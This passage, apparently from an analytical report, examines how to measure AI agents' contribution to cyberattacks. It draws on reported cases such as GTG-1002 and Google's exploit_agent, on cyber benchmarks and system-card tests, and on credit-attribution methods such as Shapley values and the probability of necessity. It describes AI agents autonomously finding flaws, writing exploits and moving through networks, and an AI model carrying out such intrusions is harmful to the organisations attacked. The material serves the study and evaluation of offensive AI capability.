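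The result here also depends on whether one counts accounts or observations. Of the 832 accounts, 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, but lateral movement makes up only 0.7% of the observations. The 6.5% is the better measure of how many attackers get this kind of help, while the 0.7% better reflects how large a part it plays in everything attackers use Claude for. A reader who saw only the 0.7% might conclude that almost no attackers use Claude for lateral movement.

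The study also seems to count one "observation" per technique per account, however often the attacker used the technique, because accounts average 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 techniques. If so, someone who asked for help with one move between machines counts the same as someone whose agent made fifty.

GTG-1002, which is in the data set, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is more than the median, but dozens of medium-risk actors have comparable profiles and several low-risk ones used more than 30. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. The score consists of up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the impact. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly related to the score (correlation 0.27).

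Guru and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call orchestration. GTG-1002's agent ran many techniques in sequence and decided for itself what to try next, and ATT&CK has no entry for that. A stage-by-party table with rows only for the stages would also leave it out. Adding an entry for each transition would fix this by recording who decided that one stage was finished and what should come next.

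The score out of 100 doesn't measure the AI's causal credit either. Guru and colleagues add its three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a case with no identified victim, for example, can still score highly. They accept that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A skilled group that did a lot of damage earns points for its own skill. Accounts using Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, but some of that difference may come from the scoring itself, because lateral movement is one of the most heavily weighted activities.

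### The work a provider cannot see

Anthropic acknowledges that in the GTG-1002 case it could see only how the group used Claude. Its logs would not show whether an operator typed commands into another window, discussed the target with colleagues or checked a stolen password by hand. The total used to calculate the activity share should include this missing work. Suppose a provider records 850 actions by the agent and 150 by people, so the agent's share is 85%. If the people took another 500 actions elsewhere, the true share is 850 out of 1,500, or 57%.

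The error always makes the provider's own model look more important than it was, but it doesn't always exaggerate the overall role of AI, because the attackers may have used another company's model for some of the missing work.

The same gap affects the 6.5%. As far as Anthropic could tell, the other 778 accounts didn't use Claude for lateral movement, but some of those attackers may have done it by hand or with another tool. Others may never have got into a network. Guru and colleagues suggest that attackers rely on models less once they are inside. That may be true, but the figures would be the same if most of the attackers never got inside.

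A victim's logs have the opposite weakness. They may contain every command that reached the network, but they don't show whether a person or an agent chose it. Several commands a second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script could also have sent them. In a test on a practice network, evaluators can avoid both problems by recording the operator's screen as well as the agent's commands.

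### Google's case with no human in the loop

A year after the GTG-1002 report, Google described an attack in which AI apparently carried out some stages entirely by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks of several agents. The main example is exploit_agent, a system that researchers found on an exposed server. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that exploit_agent compared versions of popular web software from before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit for it and ran the exploit automatically. Two months earlier, Google had said that it hadn't seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

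*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's belief that AI ran the whole attack with no human in the loop at any stage. Google's more detailed statements cover fewer stages. Otto quotes Google as saying that the attackers managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit code, and using it to gain access. In the ATT&CK terms of the earlier table, these steps extend as far as initial access.

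The server also held data taken from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access. So the intrusion went beyond initial access, but it's unclear from the press accounts whether the agent or a person ran those scripts. A careful coder would record the stages up to initial access as the agent's and the later ones as unknown. The coding scheme needs an "unknown" option, because without one a coder will probably credit the later stages to whichever party carried out the earlier ones.

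Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, also notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. The evidence therefore shows that attackers have automated these stages against real targets, but not how often the automation works.

### Human work outside the stages

People still contributed to exploit_agent. Its configuration file has a comment in Russian instructing whoever sets it up to enter their API keys (the credentials for paid AI services) "right here, not in the chat". Someone had to obtain the server and the keys and start the system, and the victim data suggests that someone was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A table that starts with reconnaissance and covers only the attack leaves all of this out.

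Whether the preparation counts depends partly on the list of stages. A coder who uses ATT&CK can record it under resource development, but weaponization in the Lockheed Martin chain doesn't obviously include building a system to carry out future attacks.

Even with a row for preparation, work on a reusable system is hard to record. Suppose a team spends 300 hours building an attack framework, and the agent then works for 10 hours on each target. If the team attacks 30 targets, the preparation comes to 10 human hours per target, and the agent's share of the hours is 50%. If it attacks 300 targets, the preparation comes to 1 hour per target, and the agent's share rises to 91%, even though each intrusion went the same way and none could have happened without the framework. Reporting the 300 hours separately, as preparation for the whole campaign, is clearer than dividing them among the intrusions.

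Some of the human work continues while the attacks are running. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, that used AI from reconnaissance to exfiltration. The human stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the automated workflows. Someone recording the stages of a single intrusion might find almost no human actions, even though a person was steering all the intrusions. In most of the report's operations, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The review comes after exfiltration, so many lists of stages don't include it.

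The builder may also be a third party. Anthropic notes that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build for itself. An attacker who downloads one does very little preparation, because the framework's human developers, who may never have heard of the attacker, have already done that work.

An evaluator assessing autonomy can leave out most of the preparation, because only human help after the run starts counts against the agent. The comment about API keys therefore doesn't make exploit_agent less autonomous in the stages it automated. An evaluator assessing misuse has to include the preparation, because it may be the hardest part for a novice. If the attacker only has to download a framework and paste in a key, almost anyone could use the agent to carry out the same stages. But if a state's engineers spent months building the framework,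 the agent's completed stages are weak evidence of what a novice could do.

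## Testing stages separately and with human help

To find out how an intrusion would have gone if someone else had done one of the stages, evaluators can repeat it on a practice network and vary how much the agent has to do alone. They can do this in four main ways.

| Test design | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole intrusion and score milestones | The agent's end-to-end success, and its conditional success at each stage | Many runs, because few of them reach the late stages |
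| Start the agent from a prepared checkpoint | The agent's success at one stage from that starting position | Building a realistic starting position for each stage |
| Help the agent when it gets stuck | How much help the agent needs to finish, and of what kind | Experts' time, and results that depend on the helper |
| Assign a human or the agent to every stage | End-to-end success for each division of the work | The number of arrangements doubles with every added stage |

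### Full runs scored by milestones

A milestone is an event in the log that shows how far an attempt has got, such as the first login to a particular machine. Evaluators let the agent attempt the whole intrusion and then note which milestones it passed. From the records of many attempts, they can calculate how often the agent completes each stage once it has reached it.

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, built 33 practice targets and scored agents this way. The agent has to break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden flag. Twenty-two of the targets resemble exercises from a security course, and the other eleven contain real, publicly known flaws. On those eleven, the published rates for an agent running on GPT-4o correspond to these counts:

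| Stage | Targets where the agent got this far | Targets where it passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target machine | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Identify the vulnerable application | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Detect the flaw | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Exploit it | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Read the flag | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Submit the answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The rates multiply to 9%, or one target in eleven, as the chain rule requires. (The paper's text gives 40% as the *failure* rate at exploitation, but the total comes out right only if 40% is the success rate.)

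The agent reached all of these starting positions on its own, so the rates apply to situations it actually gets into. But it tried to read the flag on only two targets and submitted an answer on one, so the last two rates mean very little. If the agent kept getting that far in 2 runs out of 11, evaluators would need 550 full runs to see it try to read the flag 100 times.

Evaluators also need a way to decide whether the agent passed each milestone. Gioacchini and colleagues had a language model search the logs and allowed manual corrections. For its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI left out some necessary milestones because it had trouble detecting them automatically. It also warned that the remaining milestones gave only a rough measure of progress.

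Evaluators often report the fraction of milestones an agent reached, but this doesn't reliably measure how close it came to succeeding. An agent can reach many easy milestones and still have no chance at the hard one. In AutoPenBench's cryptography tasks, the agent reached 55% of the milestones on average but solved none of the four tasks. In the network security tasks, it solved half, but reached only 8% of the milestones in the ones it failed.

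### Starting from a checkpoint

To test a single stage, evaluators start the agent at a checkpoint, a position they prepare with whatever access, passwords and notes the earlier stages would have produced. The agent's success rate on that stage is the isolated stage rate.

Checkpoints make rare successes easier to study. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its end-to-end rate is 1%. In 100 full runs, evaluators should expect one success, with a 37% chance of seeing none, and only about ten runs will reach the second stage. If they instead use checkpoints to test each stage 100 times, they should expect ten successes at each, and the typical error in the estimated end-to-end rate falls from 1 percentage point to about 0.4. This takes 200 stage attempts instead of about 110, but checkpoint tests would still be more precise with the same number of attempts.

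Some tests begin at a checkpoint and don't cover the earlier stages. In OpenAI's simulated online retailer, the agent starts with a foothold on one machine. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the attacker also started with initial access in the practice networks at the UK's AI Safety Institute. An agent that completes such a test has not shown that it can gain initial access itself.

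*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses checkpoints to estimate success on tasks that an agent never completes in full runs. In its milestone method, evaluators divide a task into milestones in a fixed order, test the agent from a checkpoint before each one, and combine the results. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to prepare the checkpoints. Evaluators can copy the state left by a human-written "golden" solution, which works even if the agent has never got that far. They can also reuse the state from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone, and this state is closer to what the agent would face in a full run.

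When an agent fails every checkpoint test, how reassuring that is depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failed try. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which an agent has failed ten tests at each of four milestones in a chain. It calculates how many tries at individual milestones a real attacker could make before evaluators could no longer say, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the chain is at most 1%. If each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the forty failed tests support that claim for at least 169 tries. If the attacker keeps all earlier progress, they support it for only 10, because the attacker then needs just one success at each milestone, and the successes needn't come in a row.

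Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of success in a real attack is never higher than its chance from the prepared checkpoint. The tests can't check this assumption, which is false if, for example, a real attacker reaches that stage with a useful password that the evaluators left out of the checkpoint.

### Helping an agent that is stuck

Evaluators can also have the agent start from the first stage and help it only where it gets stuck. They may give it a hint, such as which machine to look at, or a completed subtask, such as a piece of working code. They vary the help to find the least the agent needs to finish. Ghanem described how staff at the AI Safety Institute suggested things to try between an agent's actions. The staff treated the result as a qualitative indication of how close the agent was to a solution.

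In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) standardised the help given to agents. They took 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions and wrote a series of questions for each, ending with "What is the flag?" In the unguided version, the agent saw only the task. In the guided version, it got the questions one at a time, and its score counted only whether it answered the last one correctly.

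| Model | Unguided | Guided | Share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

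Guidance raised four scores and lowered three. Good questions are unlikely to make an agent worse, and two features of the test could explain the declines. First, each model had one attempt per task, so a small drop could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 2.5 points because it solved six tasks instead of seven. Second, an unguided agent could use its 15 steps however it liked, while a guided one had 5 steps for each question, including the last. When Zhang and colleagues gave the two best models three attempts at each task and kept the best result, guidance raised the score in six of eight comparisons and lowered it in none.

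Some questions also revealed the answers to earlier ones. In one task, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained a flaw, and the next question named the file. GPT-4o then found the flag and scored four out of five. A wrong answer in a guided test therefore doesn't stop the agent as it might in a real intrusion, and a good score on a late question may be partly due to information in the question before it.

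AutoPenBench also has a human-assisted version, in which a person sets the agent one sub-task at a time, reads its report and chooses the next. This help raised the agent's success rate from 21% (7 of 33 targets) to 64% (21 of 33). On the eleven targets with real flaws, successes rose from one to eight. The assisted agent identified the vulnerable application on all eleven and also detected the flaw on all eleven, compared with five detections when it worked alone.

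The agent still issued every command, so a count of commands would put the human's contribution at zero even though success tripled. But it's hard to say what the human contributed. The help included a plan, a choice of next step and, in the paper's example, telling the agent it had made a mistake. The software also wiped the agent's working memory after each sub-task, which Gioacchini and colleagues think helped by removing clutter. Automatic memory resets alone might have produced part of the gain.

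The person guiding the agent also had to know the vulnerabilities, as Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the published version of *AutoPenBench*. Real attackers usually don't know them, so the 64% is weak evidence of how well a novice would do with the same agent.

### Pricing help in bits

Phuong and colleagues tried to quantify human help. Their "expert best-of-N" method applies when the agent can't pass a milestone even from a checkpoint. Before each action, the software generates N candidates and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. An expert reads down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress.

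The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Højmark and colleagues count picking the option in position i as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and in this method each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

| Option the expert picks | Price in bits | Estimated chance of managing the step alone |
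|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3rd | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 10th | 6.8 | 1/110 |

The fractions for all positions (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on) add up to 1, so they can be used as the probabilities that the expert picks each position. Evaluators estimate the chance of success on a whole task by multiplying the fractions, which is equivalent to adding the bits. If an expert picks the first option, then the third, then the first, the estimated chance of success is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 48, which corresponds to 5.6 bits of help.

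This method looks attractive for dividing credit because it measures the human's contribution in bits, which can be added across steps. But the number of bits depends only on the position of the chosen option. Picking the third option counts as 3.6 bits whether an amateur could have recognised it or only a specialist could. The method is also slow, since an expert has to read several proposals at every step.

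### Checking the estimates against real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on tasks where they could measure the right answer. The ten multi-step tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. For each task they made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. They started later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one.

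They then graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

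This happened because agents can succeed without following the planned sequence, by doing steps in another order or skipping one. Suppose an agent completes an intrusion by the expected route 5% of the time and by an unplanned shortcut another 5%. Its real success rate is 10%, but perfect measurements at every milestone would still give an estimate of 5%.

The best-of-N estimates were worse. They were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. The main fault is that the method counts at least one bit of help per step, which halves the estimated chance of success even when almost any action would make progress and the agent hardly needs help. Over ten such steps, an agent with a 90% chance at each would succeed 35% of the time, but the method would estimate its chance at 1 in 1,024 at most.

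The fault matters much less at hard steps. If the proposals came in random order and 5% of them were useful, the method's estimates would average about 4.4%. If all of them were useful, the estimate would be 50% instead of 100%. So a long task with one hard step can look nearly impossible because the method's estimates for the routine steps around it are too low.

None of the ten tasks was a cyberattack, and the models are now old. But neither fault in the estimates depends on the model, and real networks offer plenty of unplanned routes. The error is also bad for safety, because a developer relying on these estimates would underestimate a dangerous agent's capabilities.

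### Hints in developers' own tests

In its cyber tests of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran each of two practice networks with three levels of help. The model got the goal and a login key, the same plus a rough plan, or partial code for the solution. No model completed either network with only the goal and key, or with the plan added. With the partial code, both o3 and o4-mini reliably completed both networks.

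The milestones help to explain why. On the larger network, the models didn't get far unaided. With a plan showing which parts of the network mattered and in roughly what order, they progressed until they had to get their own code running on the web server. With the partial code, they got past that point. So they had at least two weaknesses, finding the route and carrying out its hardest step, and a test with only one kind of help would have revealed only one of them.

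For its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, OpenAI still tested models with a rough plan but dropped the version with code because it had become too easy. Of the two GPT-5 models with practice-network results, the smaller, gpt-5-thinking-mini, completed the simplest network in two of 30 unaided trials. With hints, it became the first model to complete the online retailer network. OpenAI judged that this didn't amount to significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed so much help on the harder networks. That is a good argument about what the model can do alone but a weaker one about misuse, because a skilled operator could supply a rough plan. OpenAI's test doesn't show how many operators could do so.

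Readers also need to check how many attempts each score allows. The main unaided score in the GPT-5 card is "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, while the score with hints is for a single attempt. A model that succeeds once in 30 unaided trials has an estimated pass@12 of 40%. If it succeeded 40% of the time with hints, the two scores would be equal, even though the hints had raised its success rate per attempt from about 3% to 40%.

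The number of trials matters too. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unaided trials on the simplest network, then succeeded in 1 of 30 when OpenAI repeated the test. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail 16 times in a row more than half the time.

Hints were most useful when every unaided score was zero, which is no longer the case. In 2026 GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) places that model in the "High" category for cyber capability, and OpenAI has since placed all three GPT-5.6 models in the same category.

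Outside evaluators now also test developers' models without guidance. Irregular, a security company, tests models on both separate tasks and whole operations. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes single-objective challenges, a benchmark of complete multi-stage attacks, and another benchmark in which the model must reach a given objective on a real system without being told where to look or how to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of that model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

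Even a high unaided score doesn't measure what the same model could do with a good operator. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.4 results a lower bound because better prompting, longer runs or new kinds of interaction might bring out more capability. A person steering the agent through its weak stage is one such interaction.

### Assigning a human or the agent to every stage

To learn what a human would have achieved at a stage, evaluators have to let a human do it. The most complete design tests every possible division of the stages between the human and the agent, which makes eight divisions for three stages. In the running example, the human is good at initial access and exfiltration, and the agent is good at lateral movement. The eight results for that example are below, with H for human, G for agent, and the letters in stage order.

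| Arrangement | Initial access × lateral movement × exfiltration | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.072 |
| HHG | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.04 |
| HGH | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.576 |
| HGG | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.32 |
| GHH | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.036 |
| GHG | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.02 |
| GGH | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.288 |
| GGG | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.16 |

Like the earlier calculation, these figures assume that nothing carries over from one stage to the next. If that is true, evaluators can measure six rates, one for each party at each stage, and multiply the relevant ones to estimate the success rate of any of the eight arrangements without running it. Running the arrangements would test the assumption. If HGH succeeded in 35% of a large number of attempts instead of the predicted 57.6%, evaluators would know that the separate rates for the human and the agent don't predict how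 well they perform together.

The full design grows quickly as stages are added. With ten stages, it has 1,024 arrangements, whereas testing the stages separately requires only 20 success rates. Arrangements that rarely succeed also need many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between GHG at 2% and HHG at 4%, evaluators would need over 1,100 attempts at each, with a skilled person available for all of them. Evaluators also need new people or new networks for each attempt, because someone who has already attacked a network knows its layout.

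Evaluators can reduce the amount of testing by grouping the stages into two or three blocks, divided at the handoffs they care about. They can also test one handoff at a time by randomly choosing who continues from a shared checkpoint.

Whichever version they use, evaluators have to set the rules of the handoff in advance. They have to decide, for example, whether an agent that takes over at lateral movement gets the human's notes or only the human's access, and how long it can try before the attempt counts as a failure. In AutoPenBench, the agent began each new sub-task with a report of its earlier work but without its full memory, and a different rule might have produced a different success rate.

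Evaluators can use the eight results to measure how much the success rate changes when one party replaces the other at a single stage. Giving lateral movement to the agent raises the success rate by 50 percentage points if the human does the other two stages (from HHH to HGH), but by only 14 if the agent does them (from GHG to GGG). The agent is equally good at lateral movement in both cases, so to divide the credit, evaluators have to choose one comparison or decide how to combine them.

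## Dividing credit between the human and the agent

In the best of the eight arrangements, the human gets in, the agent handles lateral movement and the human takes the data out, and this team succeeds in 57.6% of attempts. Evaluators can use several rules to turn the eight results into credit. The agent's share ranges from none to all of the credit, depending on the rule and the starting point.

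### Removal losses overlap

Giving one of the team's stages at a time to the other party produces three removal losses.

| Contribution removed | Team's success after the swap | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human's initial access | 0.288 | 50% |
| Agent's lateral movement | 0.072 | 87.5% |
| Human's exfiltration | 0.32 | 44.4% |

Only one stage changes in each swap, so the loss depends only on how the two parties compare at that stage. At lateral movement, for example, the loss is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 87.5%. Each figure is a valid measure of how much worse the team would do without that one contribution. But the three losses add up to 182%, so they can't be shares of the credit.

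They overlap because one successful intrusion can depend on several contributions. In a hypothetical 1,000 attempts, the team completes 576. To keep the counting simple, we assume that the stages are independent and that the weaker party at a stage never succeeds where the stronger one fails.

| How many of the three contributions the success depended on | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One | 176 |
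| Two | 268 |
| All three | 112 |

Any one of the three swaps would have turned the last 112 successes into failures, so all three removal losses include them. The three losses add up to 176 + (2 × 268) + (3 × 112) = 1,048 successes, although the team had only 576.

Alternative routes have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of two independent routes that work 50% and 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 70% of the time. Removing the first route loses three-sevenths of those successes, and removing the second loses two-sevenths. The remaining two-sevenths are successes where both routes would work, so removing only one does not prevent them.

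Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when a disease has several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions attributable to each exposure may total more than 100%. It therefore uses "causal pies", sets of causes that together are enough to produce the disease, and assigns weights to classes of pie rather than to individual causes, so that the weights add up to 100%. An evaluator could similarly report that 19% of the team's successes (112 of 576) depended on all three contributions, without dividing that share among them. This is often more informative than a forced split, but it doesn't produce a single figure for the agent.

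### Replacing the stages one at a time

An evaluator can get shares that add up to the total gain by starting from a baseline, changing one stage at a time to match the team, and crediting each stage with the gain from its change. If the baseline is the agent alone, the success rate starts at 16%. It rises by 41.6 percentage points to 57.6% when the human takes over initial access and exfiltration. The credit for each of these stages depends on which one the evaluator changes first.

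| Order of replacement | Credit for initial access | Credit for exfiltration | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access, then exfiltration | 0.16 | 0.256 | 0.416 |
| Exfiltration, then initial access | 0.288 | 0.128 | 0.416 |
| Average of the two | 0.224 | 0.192 | 0.416 |

The order here is the order in which the evaluator replaces the agent with the human in the calculation, while the stages of the intrusion always run in the same sequence. The human's skill at initial access doubles the success rate. If initial access is replaced first, doubling the rate of 0.16 adds 0.16. If the human has already taken over exfiltration, the rate is 0.288, and doubling it adds 0.288. Whichever stage is replaced second gets more credit because its improvement multiplies a rate that the first replacement has already raised.

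Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe the same effect in public health. Suppose researchers estimate how many strokes would be prevented by eliminating poor diet, and then how many more by also eliminating high blood pressure. The second step can't prevent strokes that the first has already prevented. The order therefore changes each risk factor's share of the total, but not the total itself. To deal with this, they average each factor's share over all possible orders. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million orders, so they recommend sampling at least 1,000 at random.

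In the example, averaging credits 54% of the gain to the human's initial access and 46% to the human's exfiltration. The general form of this average is called the Shapley value in game theory. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide responsibility among agents that act together, partly because an agent's share never falls when its influence grows.

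Logarithms avoid the question of order altogether. The human multiplies the agent's success rate by 2 at initial access and by 1.8 at exfiltration, which makes 3.6 in all. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so log 2 + log 1.8 = log 3.6, and each stage's share is its own logarithm divided by the total:

Initial access: log 2 / log 3.6 = 54%

Exfiltration: log 1.8 / log 3.6 = 46%

The two methods agree here to the nearest percent, but their results diverge when one party is far better than the other. If the human were 100 times as good as the agent at initial access and twice as good at exfiltration, initial access would get 75% of the credit with averaging and 87% with logarithms.

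Log shares have one clear advantage for intrusions, where nobody agrees on the list of stages. If an evaluator splits exfiltration into two smaller stages, their logarithms add up to the old one and the share for initial access stays the same. With averaging, the split can change it. (If the human's factor of 1.8 came from factors of 1.2 and 1.5 at the two smaller stages, the share for initial access would slip from 53.8% to 53.2%.)

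Log shares fail if the agent never succeeds at a stage, because zero has no logarithm, but averaging still works. For example, if the agent could never get in by itself, averaging would give initial access 78% of the gain and exfiltration 22%. An evaluator who has seen no successes at a stage in 20 tries should be wary of log shares, because they will depend almost entirely on the tiny number chosen to replace the zero.

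### The baseline matters more than the rule

The human gets credit for the whole gain if the baseline is the agent alone, because the agent was already doing every stage and only the human was added. The agent gets all the credit if the baseline is the human alone. The success rate then rises from 7.2% to 57.6%, and the whole gain of 50.4 points comes from the one stage the agent took over, so there is no need to choose an order of changes or average over different orders.

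Other baselines give less extreme answers.

| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Gain to divide | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.16 | 0.416 | 0% |
| Human alone | 0.072 | 0.504 | 100% |
| Nobody attacks | 0 | 0.576 | 58% |
| The weaker party does each stage | 0.02 | 0.556 | 55% by averaging, 62% by logarithms |

For the third row, the evaluator brings in the human and the agent one at a time, in both orders. The agent adds 0.16 if it comes first and 0.504 if it joins the human, which averages 0.332, or 58% of 0.576. The fourth row starts from the worst possible division of the work and improves all three stages. This is the most direct way to make the three overlapping removal losses add up to 100%, but it compares the team with an arrangement nobody would choose.

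A misuse assessment compares the team with the human alone, which gives a gain of 50.4 points, and an autonomy assessment needs only the agent's own 16%. Neither assessment needs the 58% share, which looks the fairest but would change if a more skilled human joined the same agent. None of these shares is the true one, so an evaluator who publishes a share has to name the baseline along with the rule.

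The 100% is the agent's share of the improvement over the human alone. The human still supplied two stages, and without that help the agent would have succeeded 16% of the time.

### Crediting whoever came first or last

Replacing the agent in the human-agent-human team would reduce the team's success by 87.5%, but the agent would get no credit under two rules that need no arithmetic. Some people would credit whoever got into the network, because nothing else could have happened without that access. Others would credit whoever took the data, because that completed the crime. The human did both, and so would get all the credit under either rule.

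Both rules fail because they ignore how well the human and the agent performed. In the agent-human-agent arrangement, which succeeds only 2% of the time, they would give the agent all the credit, even though the human would have done better at both of the agent's stages. The end-to-end success rate is the product of the stages' success rates, so their order doesn't affect it. The first or last stage can also be trivial.

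It is not always clear whether a human or an AI acted first. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the first actor was a human if the intrusion chain includes preparation, but an AI if it starts with reconnaissance.

Replacing the stages in the order they happen is a milder version of the same mistake. Chronological order is only one of the possible orders, and it favours late stages. In the example, it gives exfiltration 0.256 and initial access 0.16, even though the human's advantage over the agent is greater at initial access.

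### Whether one intrusion would have failed

Success rates describe many attempts. An investigator usually has a single intrusion that has already succeeded, and wants to know whether it would have failed without the agent. Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity" is a measure for this situation. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that the cause and the outcome both occurred. For the agent in the example, it is

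PN = P(failure if the human had done lateral movement | the agent did it and the intrusion succeeded)

Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can run the same attempt twice with a different party at the second stage. Tian and Pearl show that success rates are enough to calculate it under two assumptions. One, which they call exogeneity, is that who did the stage had nothing to do with how easy the attempt was. Testers can ensure this by assigning the parties at random. The other is monotonicity, which here means that the weaker party never succeeds where the stronger one fails. The formula is then

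PN = (0.576 − 0.072) / 0.576 = 0.875

This equals the agent's removal loss because, under monotonicity, the 72 attempts in 1,000 that would succeed with the human at lateral movement are all among the 576 that succeed with the agent there. The other 504 would have failed with the human, and 504 is 87.5% of 576.

Monotonicity is a doubtful assumption for people and agents because they tend to fail in different ways. A person who is worse at lateral movement on average may still recognise an unusual network that the agent cannot handle. Tian and Pearl prove that without monotonicity, the removal loss is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity.

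Stage results can also give an upper bound. In 1,000 attempts at initial access, the human gets in 800 times and the agent would get in 400 times. At most 200 of the agent's successes can be among the 200 attempts where the human fails, so at least 200 must be among the attempts where the human succeeds. The agent would therefore have failed in 400 to 600 of the human's 800 successes. If the later stages turn out the same whoever got in, the probability that the human's initial access was necessary is between 50% and 75%. The same reasoning gives 44% to 56% for the human's exfiltration and 87.5% to 100% for the agent's lateral movement.

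These bounds matter if someone wants a yes-or-no verdict. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often treated a cause as legally responsible if it more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. The agent meets this test because it multiplies the chance of success by eight. The human's contributions don't, since initial access exactly doubles the chance and exfiltration multiplies it by 1.8. Yet the probability of necessity may still exceed one half for both. Tian and Pearl call the courts' rule conservative because it can exclude such causes.

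The probability of necessity applies to attempts that succeeded. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the cause would have turned a failure into a success. The human working alone fails 92.8% of the time, and the agent's help with lateral movement would turn 0.504/0.928, or 54%, of those failures into successes (again under both assumptions). This measure is closer to what worries people about misuse, because it concerns attackers who don't yet have the agent.

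Probabilities of necessity, like removal losses, don't divide credit, since they add up to at least 182% for this team. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines the two approaches for a single recorded sequence of actions. Its method uses the record to infer the hidden circumstances in which the actions took place, estimates the effects of replacing some of them, and averages those effects so that the credits add up. For one success by the team, with the agent alone as the baseline and the simplifying assumptions used above, initial access gets 39% of the credit and exfiltration gets 33%. The remaining 28% is the share of such cases in which the agent alone would have succeeded. The credits for initial access and exfiltration are in the same 54-to-46 proportion as before.

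### When there was a backup

Suppose the agent reached the file server, but the operator had a spare password that would certainly have opened it. The intrusion would have succeeded without the agent, so the probability of necessity is zero. Many people will find that too low, since the agent reached the server and nobody used the password.

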